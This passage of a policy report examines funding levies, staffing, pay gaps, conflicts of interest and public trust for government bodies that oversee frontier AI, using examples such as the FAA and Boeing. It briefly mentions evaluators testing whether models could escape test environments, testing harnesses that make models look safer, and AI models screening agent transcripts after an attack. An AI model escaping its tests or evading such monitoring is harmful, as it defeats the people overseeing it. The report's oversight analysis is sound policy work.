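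Accounting rules also affect the size of the levy. Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). By that method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion, and its bill in the two-company version would rise from $32.1 million to $38.9 million. The date matters too, because Anthropic's revenue jumped within a single month and the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). A levy should therefore use audited revenue for the whole previous year and define how to count partner sales.

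If the largest payer refused to pay, the body would lose most of its capacity, while the company would save almost nothing relative to its finances. In the two-company version, the body would lose Anthropic's $51.9 million and keep $32.1 million, a little more than IFP's limited centre would need. It would have to dismiss more than 100 of its roughly 170 staff. In the four-company version, a refusal by Alphabet would leave the body with $38.0 million.

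A reserve would be the better way to cover the gap. With a full year's budget saved, the body could cover Anthropic's missing share for about 19 months, which may be long enough to win a lawsuit. Building the reserve would cost each company one extra year's levy. The body could instead ask the other companies to cover the gap, as happens under the European fee when one platform reaches its limit, but OpenAI would then owe the whole $84 million, or 0.17% of its revenue. It could afford this but would probably go to court. The law should also make payment a condition of operating, as New York's does, and should never let a company withhold money because it disputes a finding.

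### Using different money for different jobs

Nguyen and colleagues would bar industry from funding the work of defining "safe" and "tested", but let companies pay for shared testing tools. They suggest MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks, as a possible home for the tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

The rule is right to protect the writing of definitions. A lenient evaluator can wrongly pass one model, but a lenient definition lets every developer pass honestly, and later audits will not reveal the problem. The rule is also affordable. In IFP's estimate, the two parts that include standards come to $34.8 million before support staff and overheads, and most of this would go on building evaluations and dealing with industry. The definitions alone should therefore cost much less. One government could pay for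 them, or several could share the cost, which might also ease foreign allies' doubts about an American body.

Taken literally, though, the rule goes too far. Nguyen and colleagues write that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process. That would exclude a compulsory levy set by a fixed formula, even though the companies paying it could not reduce it by complaining. It could even exclude ordinary taxes, because AI companies pay some of them. The rule should forbid voluntary contributions and any payment whose amount the company can negotiate. An appropriation may be no safer than a levy if the government of the day wants a particular result.

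Testing tools also need protection from funders' influence. A model might complete 10% of the hacking tasks in a shared testing program that gives it one attempt at each and no way to run its own code. With ten attempts and the right software, it might complete 40%. A company that paid for the weaker program could make its models look safer without changing the definition of "safe". Evaluators should therefore be able to inspect and change the tools, and public money should fund some competing ones.

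Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to promise both money and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. This would stop a developer from paying on time while quietly limiting what the evaluators can see. A voluntary agreement needs such a clause more than a law does, because a law can require access separately.

It would be sensible to fund standards and enforcement through appropriations, preferably for several years at a time, and testing through a levy. Fines should go to the national treasury, because a body that kept them would have a financial reason to find violations. But separate accounts would prevent managers from moving spare testing money to standards work that has run out, and a new body will often misjudge what each job needs.

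### Signs of financial dependence

The simplest test is to estimate how long the body could keep its staff without its largest funder. If it could keep them for only a few months, that funder has power over it even without making a threat. Government bodies should pass the same test, with the finance ministry as the funder. CAISI would do badly, because almost all its money comes from one yearly decision and a loan that was due to run out.

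Free computing can create the same dependence without appearing in the budget. If a developer gives an evaluator $5 million in model credits each year and then ends the gift, the evaluator has to replace the credits or stop the tests. The body should record such credits at their market price alongside its cash income, and keep enough money to buy the computing for its most important tests.

Outsiders should be suspicious when a developer offers new money or threatens to withdraw existing funding while a report on one of its models is unfinished. But a developer's support is not always a bad sign. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to ABC News. It may want competent testing, or it may prefer a research centre to a regulator with power over it. The first explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI still supported a larger budget after CAISI published a damaging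 report on one of its models.

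## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Even with secure funding, an oversight body has to find people who can examine a frontier model, and most of them could earn several times as much at the companies it oversees. IFP's plan for an equipped CAISI would require about 150 technical posts. Developers, other governments and non-profit evaluators compete for the same people.

### The skills it needs

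| Skill | What these staff do | What the body must take on trust without them |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Build tests and the software around a model, and read its working | What the model can do |
| Security | Attack safeguards and look for ways out of test environments | Whether the model could escape or thieves could copy it |
| Biology | Judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon | Which answers are dangerous |
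| Machine learning research | Work out how training produced a behaviour | Why the model misbehaved and whether the repair works |
| Investigation | Interview employees and reconstruct events from computer logs | What happened in an accident |
| Law | Draft demands for evidence and defend decisions in court | What the company has to hand over |

Without evaluators, scientists or lawyers, an oversight body can only repeat the test results that developers report. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95% of the tasks in a test of laboratory skills. An evaluator can find out whether the model or the test was at fault, but this is slow. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was flawed. A biologist can tell whether the 5% of tasks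 that the model completed are the hardest steps in making a weapon. If the company sends only a summary, a lawyer can demand the raw results.

The mix of staff a body needs depends on its powers. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams, which work on the security of agents, tests in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, hacking, frontier models, and partnerships with industry. None is a team of investigators or lawyers, as one would expect at a centre that cannot compel anyone to do anything.

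### What the FAA left to Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate the risk of regulators depending on a company's own checks. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but American law lets it delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 40 oversaw them. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

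The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It recommended reviewing whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists. In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew of the result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions, so hiring experts would not have been enough.

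The FAA had practical reasons to delegate checks to company employees. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the system in January 2020. Congress kept the system but tightened the FAA's control over those company employees in December 2020.

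An AI oversight body will have to leave many tests to developers, which have more staff and computing power. It therefore needs enough experts of its own to choose which tests to repeat and to notice when a change to a model has made an earlier test out of date.

### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its job advert, *Expression of Interest*. It pays more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a technical allowance to a base salary. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

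Most U.S. federal salaries are capped at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, March 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The European Commission (2026) advertised AI Office posts in July in the upper two of its four grades for contract staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found earlier adverts offering $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. RegImpact's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024) put pay for lawyers and policy officers at about €4,100 to €8,600 a month in late 2024.

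AI developers pay far more than government does. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs often earn twice the federal pay ceiling at AI companies, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) puts pay for software engineers at OpenAI between $238,000 and $1.34 million.

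| Employer and post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, recent adverts | $55,000–120,000, with little tax |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–145,000 (about $87,000–195,000) |
| US government, ordinary ceiling | $195,200 |
| US government, ceiling with bonuses | $250,600 |
| Developer, new PhD | About $390,000 |
| Developer, median software engineer | Over $500,000 |
| Developer, senior researcher | About $976,000 or more |

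The figures for software engineers come from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. Developers' pay packages usually include shares, which can lose value, so the totals are less certain than a government salary.

Raising 20 senior posts at an American body from the public pay ceiling to half of market pay would cost about $5.9 million a year, before any increase in pensions and payroll taxes. Half of a senior researcher's $976,000 is $488,000, which is $292,800 above the ceiling. The $5.9 million is 7% of an $84 million budget, but 59% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Raising 20 of AISI's top salaries to the same level would cost about £4.4 million.

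If the body instead aimed for $250,000, half of a median software engineer's pay, the 20 rises would cost only $1.1 million, and it could pay them as bonuses under the existing limit. But if all 150 technical staff started at the ceiling and wanted $488,000 too, raising their pay would cost $44 million, more than half the budget. A body that pays a few people much more than their colleagues therefore needs a clear reason for each exception.

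### Obstacles besides pay

American agencies fill ordinary posts under rules for ranking and selecting candidates, which were meant to prevent favouritism but also slow hiring. Until 2028, an exemption lets agencies skip most of these steps for technical AI posts. Salvador and colleagues point out that the exemption makes it easier to choose among applicants but doesn't attract them. They also cite a 2018 count in which government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

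Selection can also miss the right people. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to identify specialists in a narrow field. For example, a panel that doesn't know who an applicant is may not realise that she invented the test it wants to use. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Its technical applicants still face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

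Wallich also says that rigid promotion frustrates staff. AISI's pay bands are at most £10,000 wide, with £10,000 gaps between them. However good her work is, a researcher earning £95,000, the top of one band, needs a promotion to level 5 to earn £105,000.

Security clearance excludes many foreign experts. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor visas, but the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, needed for full access to secret work, usually requires ten. One AISI biology post needs the highest clearance, which largely restricts it to British nationals, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. CAISI requires all employees to be American citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

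An oversight body can make it easier to employ foreign researchers by separating secret work from the rest. They could build general tests of hacking or deception, while a smaller group with security clearance handled weapons questions. The people who designed a test might then never learn how a model did on it, which would make the test harder to improve.

Political risk is harder to fix. CAISI has lost two directors since April 2026, one reportedly because he had once worked for Anthropic. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of security flaws, but did not name CAISI among the agencies involved (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). A researcher who leaves a developer for such a centre risks giving up a high salary for a job that has little influence or ends when policy next changes.

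Researchers also want to work with the newest models. IFP reports that the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. The AI Security Institute has an advantage because it offers staff access to several frontier models before release. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*.

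### Recruitment so far

AISI has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Money is unlikely to be the main attraction, because AISI's highest advertised salary is about a fifth of what a senior researcher can earn at an AI developer. It also advertises influence on how governments handle AI, freedom from commercial pressure and the chance to publish. Recruiters would stress these benefits anyway, but the pay gap suggests that they do help to attract staff.

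The AI Security Institute's growth may have slowed. Its advert *Research Director*, from about August 2025, already described a technical team of 100. In October 2026 the institute listed eight openings, but at least four were general invitations to express interest, including one for research director.

Several of AISI's leaders have also changed. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI kept some of her knowledge by making her vice-chair. An interim director led the institute earlier in the year, and by the end of November it had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime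 Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

CAISI is in a worse position. ABC News reported in November that the center had lost staff, and at the end of September all six of its teams said they were not hiring. It has no permanent director or published work, so it may have trouble filling the 34 new posts requested for 2027.

The EU AI Office has grown, but only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission includes administrative assistants and lawyers in the total, as well as technology specialists. The units for regulation and compliance and for the risks of advanced models have 71 staff between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

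Transformer found that the Office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds but still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. One of its early safety recruits came from AISI, which helped Europe but didn't add to the number of people worldwide who can do this work. The shortage extends beyond the Office. In its draft budget for 2028 to 2034, the Commission asks for 2,500 more computing and technology staff across EU bodies, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

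The Incubator for AI, a British team that builds AI tools for the civil service, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25. Its department said the shortfall was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment", in reply to a freedom of information request reported by the Financial Times and relayed by Fudzilla. The Incubator had 46 employees in early June 2025, but ministers had promised 70. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reports that it had already passed 40 by the start of September 2024. At that pace, the remaining 24 posts would take at least three years to fill.

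The department later rejected claims of hiring problems and said that finding the best people takes time. The Incubator's average salary was £67,300, almost double the civil service median, and recent adverts had drawn nearly 250 applications. These figures suggest that selection was slow or too few applicants were suitable, rather than that people weren't interested in general. The Incubator doesn't evaluate frontier models, so its experience is only a rough guide to hiring for an oversight body.

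### Paying more and borrowing people

American agencies could pay some experts more under existing rules. The government's personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the usual limit for particular jobs, and NIST has separate pay scales for senior scientists. Salvador and colleagues also want Congress to let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each outside the normal hiring and pay rules, as the Pentagon already can. Paying 20 such experts half of market pay would cost the extra $5.9 million a year worked out above. This is probably the best-value remedy, because one person who has trained frontier models can direct the work of several less experienced colleagues. But special pay depends on continued approval. If a new government withdraws it, the body could lose the people it most needs, because they would have the best offers elsewhere.

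Fixed terms attract people who would not make government a career. The US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced in December 2025, plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Such terms are short for work that takes months to learn. If a new evaluator needs six months to become useful, a team of 40 on two-year terms has ten people learning at any time and loses 20 each year. Four-year terms would halve both numbers. The EU AI Office's contracts start at one year and can run to six in total. That is long enough to learn the work, but after six years the Office has to let experienced people go or find them another kind of contract.

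The body can borrow staff from other employers through secondments. A long-standing American programme lets agencies do this with universities, non-profits and government-funded laboratories, which can share the cost. The Pentagon can also borrow people from companies, and Salvador and colleagues want other agencies to be able to do so for AI. Universities are a good source of staff for testing work. An engineer on loan from a developer would know more about its systems, but she shouldn't help judge its models because the developer would still decide her next promotion. IFP considers secondments a useful stopgap, but not enough to staff even a limited CAISI.

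A reserve would let outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their jobs. Salvador and colleagues suggest a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. An AI oversight body could use reservists in an emergency, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, when it would need many investigators for a few weeks. Employees of the company involved could not take part, and those of its rivals would have an interest in the outcome. The reserve would therefore need many members from universities and ordinary security companies, with clearance arranged in advance.

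### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a government-funded National AI Laboratory, which an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department. Laboratories of this kind, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, can set their own salaries and hire without civil service rules. The federation also expects freedom to publish to attract people, since many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs despite the much lower pay.

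A small version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee, including all costs, or just over half the $350,000 that IFP allows for a technical post at CAISI. A laboratory on that budget could hire faster than the government but could not pay much more.

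Setting up such a laboratory takes roughly 12 to 18 months, during which developers may release several new models. The Commerce Department must have enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's work, so the laboratory cannot replace CAISI. Other government laboratories have complained of micromanagement, and some have drifted into work outside their original purpose.

The laboratory makes most sense for long-term research and building tests. Decisions about a particular company should stay with public officials, whom courts and legislators can question more easily.

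### Contractors and AI evaluators

The body can hire contractors faster than permanent staff, and it has no reason to employ a specialist in virus design full time if it needs one for six weeks a year. Contractors may also work for developers, so the body should publish their other clients and keep someone on staff who can repeat a sample of their tests. Otherwise it would depend on its contractors much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

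AI can take over some of the work, especially tasks whose results people can check. METR and Redwood's investigators received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' actions after the July attack. If reading each of 1,000 transcripts took half an hour, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months. If a model picked out 100 suspicious ones and the investigator read those plus a random 100 of the rest, she would need only 100 hours. If none of the random 100 contained anything important, she could be 95% confident that the model had missed something important in no more than about 3% of the others, or 27 transcripts. This is good enough for finding common problems, but it could miss a single transcript that explains the attack.

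Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

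Using AI as an evaluator could also compromise the body's independence. If the body uses OpenAI's model to grade OpenAI's products, the company being assessed has also trained the grader. Sending Anthropic's confidential documents to a Google model could reveal them to a competitor. The body can avoid these problems by running open-weight models on its own computers, though such models are some months behind the best ones. It should use AI to sort evidence and write test software, but people should decide what to test and what the results mean.

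### Moving between industry and the body

People who have worked at a developer know how its teams train models, which tests are easy to game and where the records are. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the British government. Evaluators who leave to join a developer can help too, because they may persuade it to take a weakness seriously. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it, and one who has just come from a developer may still have friends or shares there.

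Research on finance suggests that the hope of a job can make people either more lenient or tougher on the companies they scrutinize. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave more generous ratings to companies they later joined, especially shortly before they moved. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had mostly been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because winning hard cases impressed employers. AI evaluators who move to developers would be more like the analysts, who were judging their future employers, than the lawyers, most of whom joined firms that defend companies against the SEC.

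In 2026 a dispute arose in Britain over Matt Clifford's plan to hold a public job and an industry job at once. Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to help it, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026).

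News that Clifford would manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the committee chair who had also asked about voluntary safety commitments, wrote in a House of Commons letter that his roles at ARIA and Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest". On 7 September Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA to keep his new job from becoming a distraction. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that he presented the departure as his own choice, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

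Clifford stayed until 6 November under more detailed terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and had to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, where an official stays out of the affected decisions. McDonald did not name any in his reply, but he asked officials to consider stronger procedures.

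ARIA funds research but does not regulate anyone. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend at an AI oversight body, because nearly every decision would affect Anthropic or its competitors. A chair who worked for Anthropic could stay out of its cases and still benefit it by delaying OpenAI's next model.

| Rule | What it guards against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Going easy on a company in return for a job | Makes the body less attractive to recruits |
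| Divestment | Profiting from one's own decisions | Recruits must sell shares that may rise in value |
| Recusal | Judging a former employer | Leaves fewer experts for that company's cases |

American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it does not usually stop them from taking a job at a company they oversaw. If the body banned staff from taking such jobs, it would probably need to pay them during the ban. For a researcher who earned $195,200 a year for three years, a further year at the same salary would add a third to the cost of employing her. The body could save money by limiting the ban to leaders and to staff who had recently assessed the company. A year is long enough for much of what they know about unreleased models to go out of date.

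Divestment is the cleanest rule for shares, because recusal does little to stop someone from hoping that a former employer's share price will rise. The body should require recruits to sell their shares in all AI developers, since a finding against one may raise the price of another. Salvador and colleagues count divestment among the reasons experts avoid government. Selling became easier for Anthropic's staff when the company listed on the stock market in November, because they no longer need to find a private buyer.

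Recusal works best for junior staff with narrow jobs. Suppose a body has ten biologists, four of them from the same developer. If those four stay out of that developer's cases, the other six can manage the work. If the head of the team also came from that developer, somebody else must have the authority to sign the report. A sensible policy would combine divestment for everyone, two years of recusal from a former employer's cases, and a paid cooling-off year for leaders. No one should work for the body and a developer at the same time.

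### Signs of a staffing failure

Managers can estimate how much work they lose to turnover. If a share *t* of the staff leaves each year, each vacancy lasts *h* years and a replacement needs *r* years to become useful, the share of capacity lost is roughly

*t* × (*h* + *r*)

If 30% of a 150-person body's staff leave each year, and each post takes six months to fill and another six months to learn, the body loses 30% of its capacity, equivalent to 45 people. Cutting the hiring time to three months would recover a quarter of that loss, and cutting turnover to 10% would recover two thirds. A body should therefore publish its turnover and how long its posts stay empty, as well as its headcount.

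Headcount can hide a serious gap in expertise. A body with 140 employees may have only one who can test a model's knowledge of viruses, and if she resigns, it will have to stop that work or trust the company. An underspent salary budget is another early warning of staffing problems, as at the Incubator for AI. Others are several interim leaders in a row, or several evaluators leaving to join a company soon after clearing its model.

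Outsiders can also judge how well the body is staffed from its reports. If the reports mostly quote developers' own tests, identify no errors in them and include no tests that the body designed, its staff probably can't check what the companies tell them. Outsiders can count how many of a report's main findings come from the body's own work, and see whether that number falls after a specialist leaves.

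## What the public wants and whom it trusts to oversee AI

Most people will never read an oversight body's reports. Citizens mostly lack the expertise and information to judge AI systems, as Leidorf-Tidå and König point out in *Designing for trust*, so they depend on regulators to do it for them. Large majorities in Britain and the United States want somebody to oversee AI, but they have much less confidence in the governments that would have to create the overseer.

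### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trusting a body means expecting it to do a particular job well and honestly, and relying on it without checking all its work. A body is trustworthy if it really is competent, honest and reliable at that job. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that the aim should be for people to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to trust more, and that they need evidence they can judge to do this. She also stresses that trust concerns particular tasks. A parent may trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus.

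People sometimes trust a body that lacks the necessary competence. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities around the world relied on the FAA's certificates, although the FAA could not judge Boeing's checks.

British health officials had the opposite problem after a 1998 paper, later retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. They correctly said the vaccine was safe, but many parents did not believe them. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Parents had some reason for doubt, because ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

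A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to make decisions, even decisions they dislike. The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) distinguish having a right to rule, which is a moral question, from being widely believed to have one, which surveys can measure. Someone can trust METR's findings about a model without thinking that METR has any right to take the model off the market, and people who expect the tax office to make mistakes may still accept its right to collect taxes.

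Lawmakers sometimes confuse trust in AI with acceptance of its risks. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the EU for defining the trustworthiness of AI by whether its risks are acceptable. An employee may accept the risks of a system her job requires her to use and still not trust it.

### Support for an independent regulator

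In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, polled 1,928 UK adults. The Institute's *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought it important "that AI is regulated independently" and only 1% thought it not at all important. According to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, the Institute publicised this as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers".

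The question as Parker gives it does not mention a new body or its powers. In response to other questions, 85% wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, 89% wanted them to be able to halt the use of tools found to cause harm, and 82% supported mandatory safety tests. The headline is therefore a fair summary of several answers, but it combines them into a single proposal.

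In the same poll, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Since 89% wanted independent regulation, at least 73% must have held both views (89 + 84 − 100). *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), which republishes the Institute's press release with some added figures, reports that 59% do not trust the government and 51% do not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest.

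The British public thus wants a regulator that neither ministers nor companies control, but only ministers and Parliament can create one with legal powers. Founders can use the poll to argue for fixed terms, limited grounds for dismissal and a right to publish, but it does not show that people would trust whatever body the government sets up.

American surveys also find strong support for oversight in general. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for RAND, a research organisation, in March and April 2025, asking how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher and 48% answered ten. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 77% of registered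 voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

Respondents no longer agreed when RAND asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership, but the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted every option. Of those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The answers are also weak evidence of what people want from oversight, because someone who would trust a company to run a model may still want an outsider to inspect it.

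### Confidence in companies, governments and experts

Americans' trust in possible overseers seems to vary widely from poll to poll, partly because the polls measure different things. In spring 2026, Fathom's *AI Governance* asked whom people trusted to govern AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) asked in February how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In June, Gallup (2026) asked about confidence in institutions generally, without mentioning AI.

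| Survey | What it counts | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Trust to govern AI | 61% | 51% for federal agencies, 37% for elected officials |
| Pew Research Center | More than "not too much" confidence on AI | At most 41% | At most 33% |
| Gallup | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in general | 20% for large technology companies | 27% for the presidency, 9% for Congress |

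Much of the difference depends on which answers the pollster counts as confidence. Gallup also offers the answer "some" confidence, which 38% chose for large technology companies. Including them raises the companies' figure from 20% to 58%, close to Fathom's 61%.

The name used for the institution also affects people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports an earlier survey in which 44% of people trusted "the U.S." a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust. When Pew asked about "confidence" in "the U.S. government" in February 2026, 67% gave a negative answer. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but some people probably trust their country more than its government.

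Americans do not seem to trust the government's judgement more than that of companies. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies have a net trust score of −14 for using AI responsibly (the share who trust them minus the share who distrust them), and the federal government scores even lower. People in North America and Europe are also more sceptical than people elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

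Fathom found that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts, more than any other group, and that the ranking was the same in all three of its surveys. Fathom has an interest in this result because it argues for giving outside experts a larger role in oversight, but British evidence points the same way. In the 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the government department responsible for science and technology, 73% of adults agreed that scientists should take an active role in informing public policy debates. Informing a debate is a smaller role than deciding it, so these polls more clearly support letting experts establish what a model can do than letting them decide whether to ban it.

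Americans' support for international oversight of AI weakens if the United States would have to give up control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that in Fathom's survey of 2,036 people, 47% supported international cooperation on AI, but only 34% did if it required ceding US control. The 13-point drop is well outside the poll's margin of error of roughly two points. When asked to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on human-level AI, while 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its own path. Republicans were the only group that preferred national control.

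### How party affects the answers

Pew Research Center asked Americans the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table gives the share with little or no confidence.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Government to regulate AI: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
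| Companies to use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The national figure for the government rose by only five points, from 62% to 67%, but the gap between the parties swung by 29 points. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats in 2024 and 13 points less doubtful in 2026, probably because people thought of the president when they read "the U.S. government". The parties' views of companies moved in the same direction, perhaps because several technology leaders had become close to Trump. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* likewise found that most Democrats and independents doubted government policy in 2026, while Republicans were divided.

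If Americans come to see an oversight body as part of the president's team, it may lose the trust of half the country and gain the trust of the other half each time the White House changes party. Average trust could stay steady despite these swings. The president's opponents and supporters therefore both have a practical reason to want some distance between the body and the White House, although the *Slaughter* ruling limits how much distance the law can guarantee.

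### Experiments on how people would design a regulator

In an ordinary poll, people can approve of safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation all at once. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between hypothetical proposals that differ in several features. Researchers assign the features at random, so they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

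People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The choice between government and firms made only about a quarter as much difference. By the same calculation, the government option won about 53% of the time when the two proposals differed on this point. International rules had a similarly small advantage over national ones.

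Preferences also varied by country. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents wanted national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries favoured international rules. About 39% of participants failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

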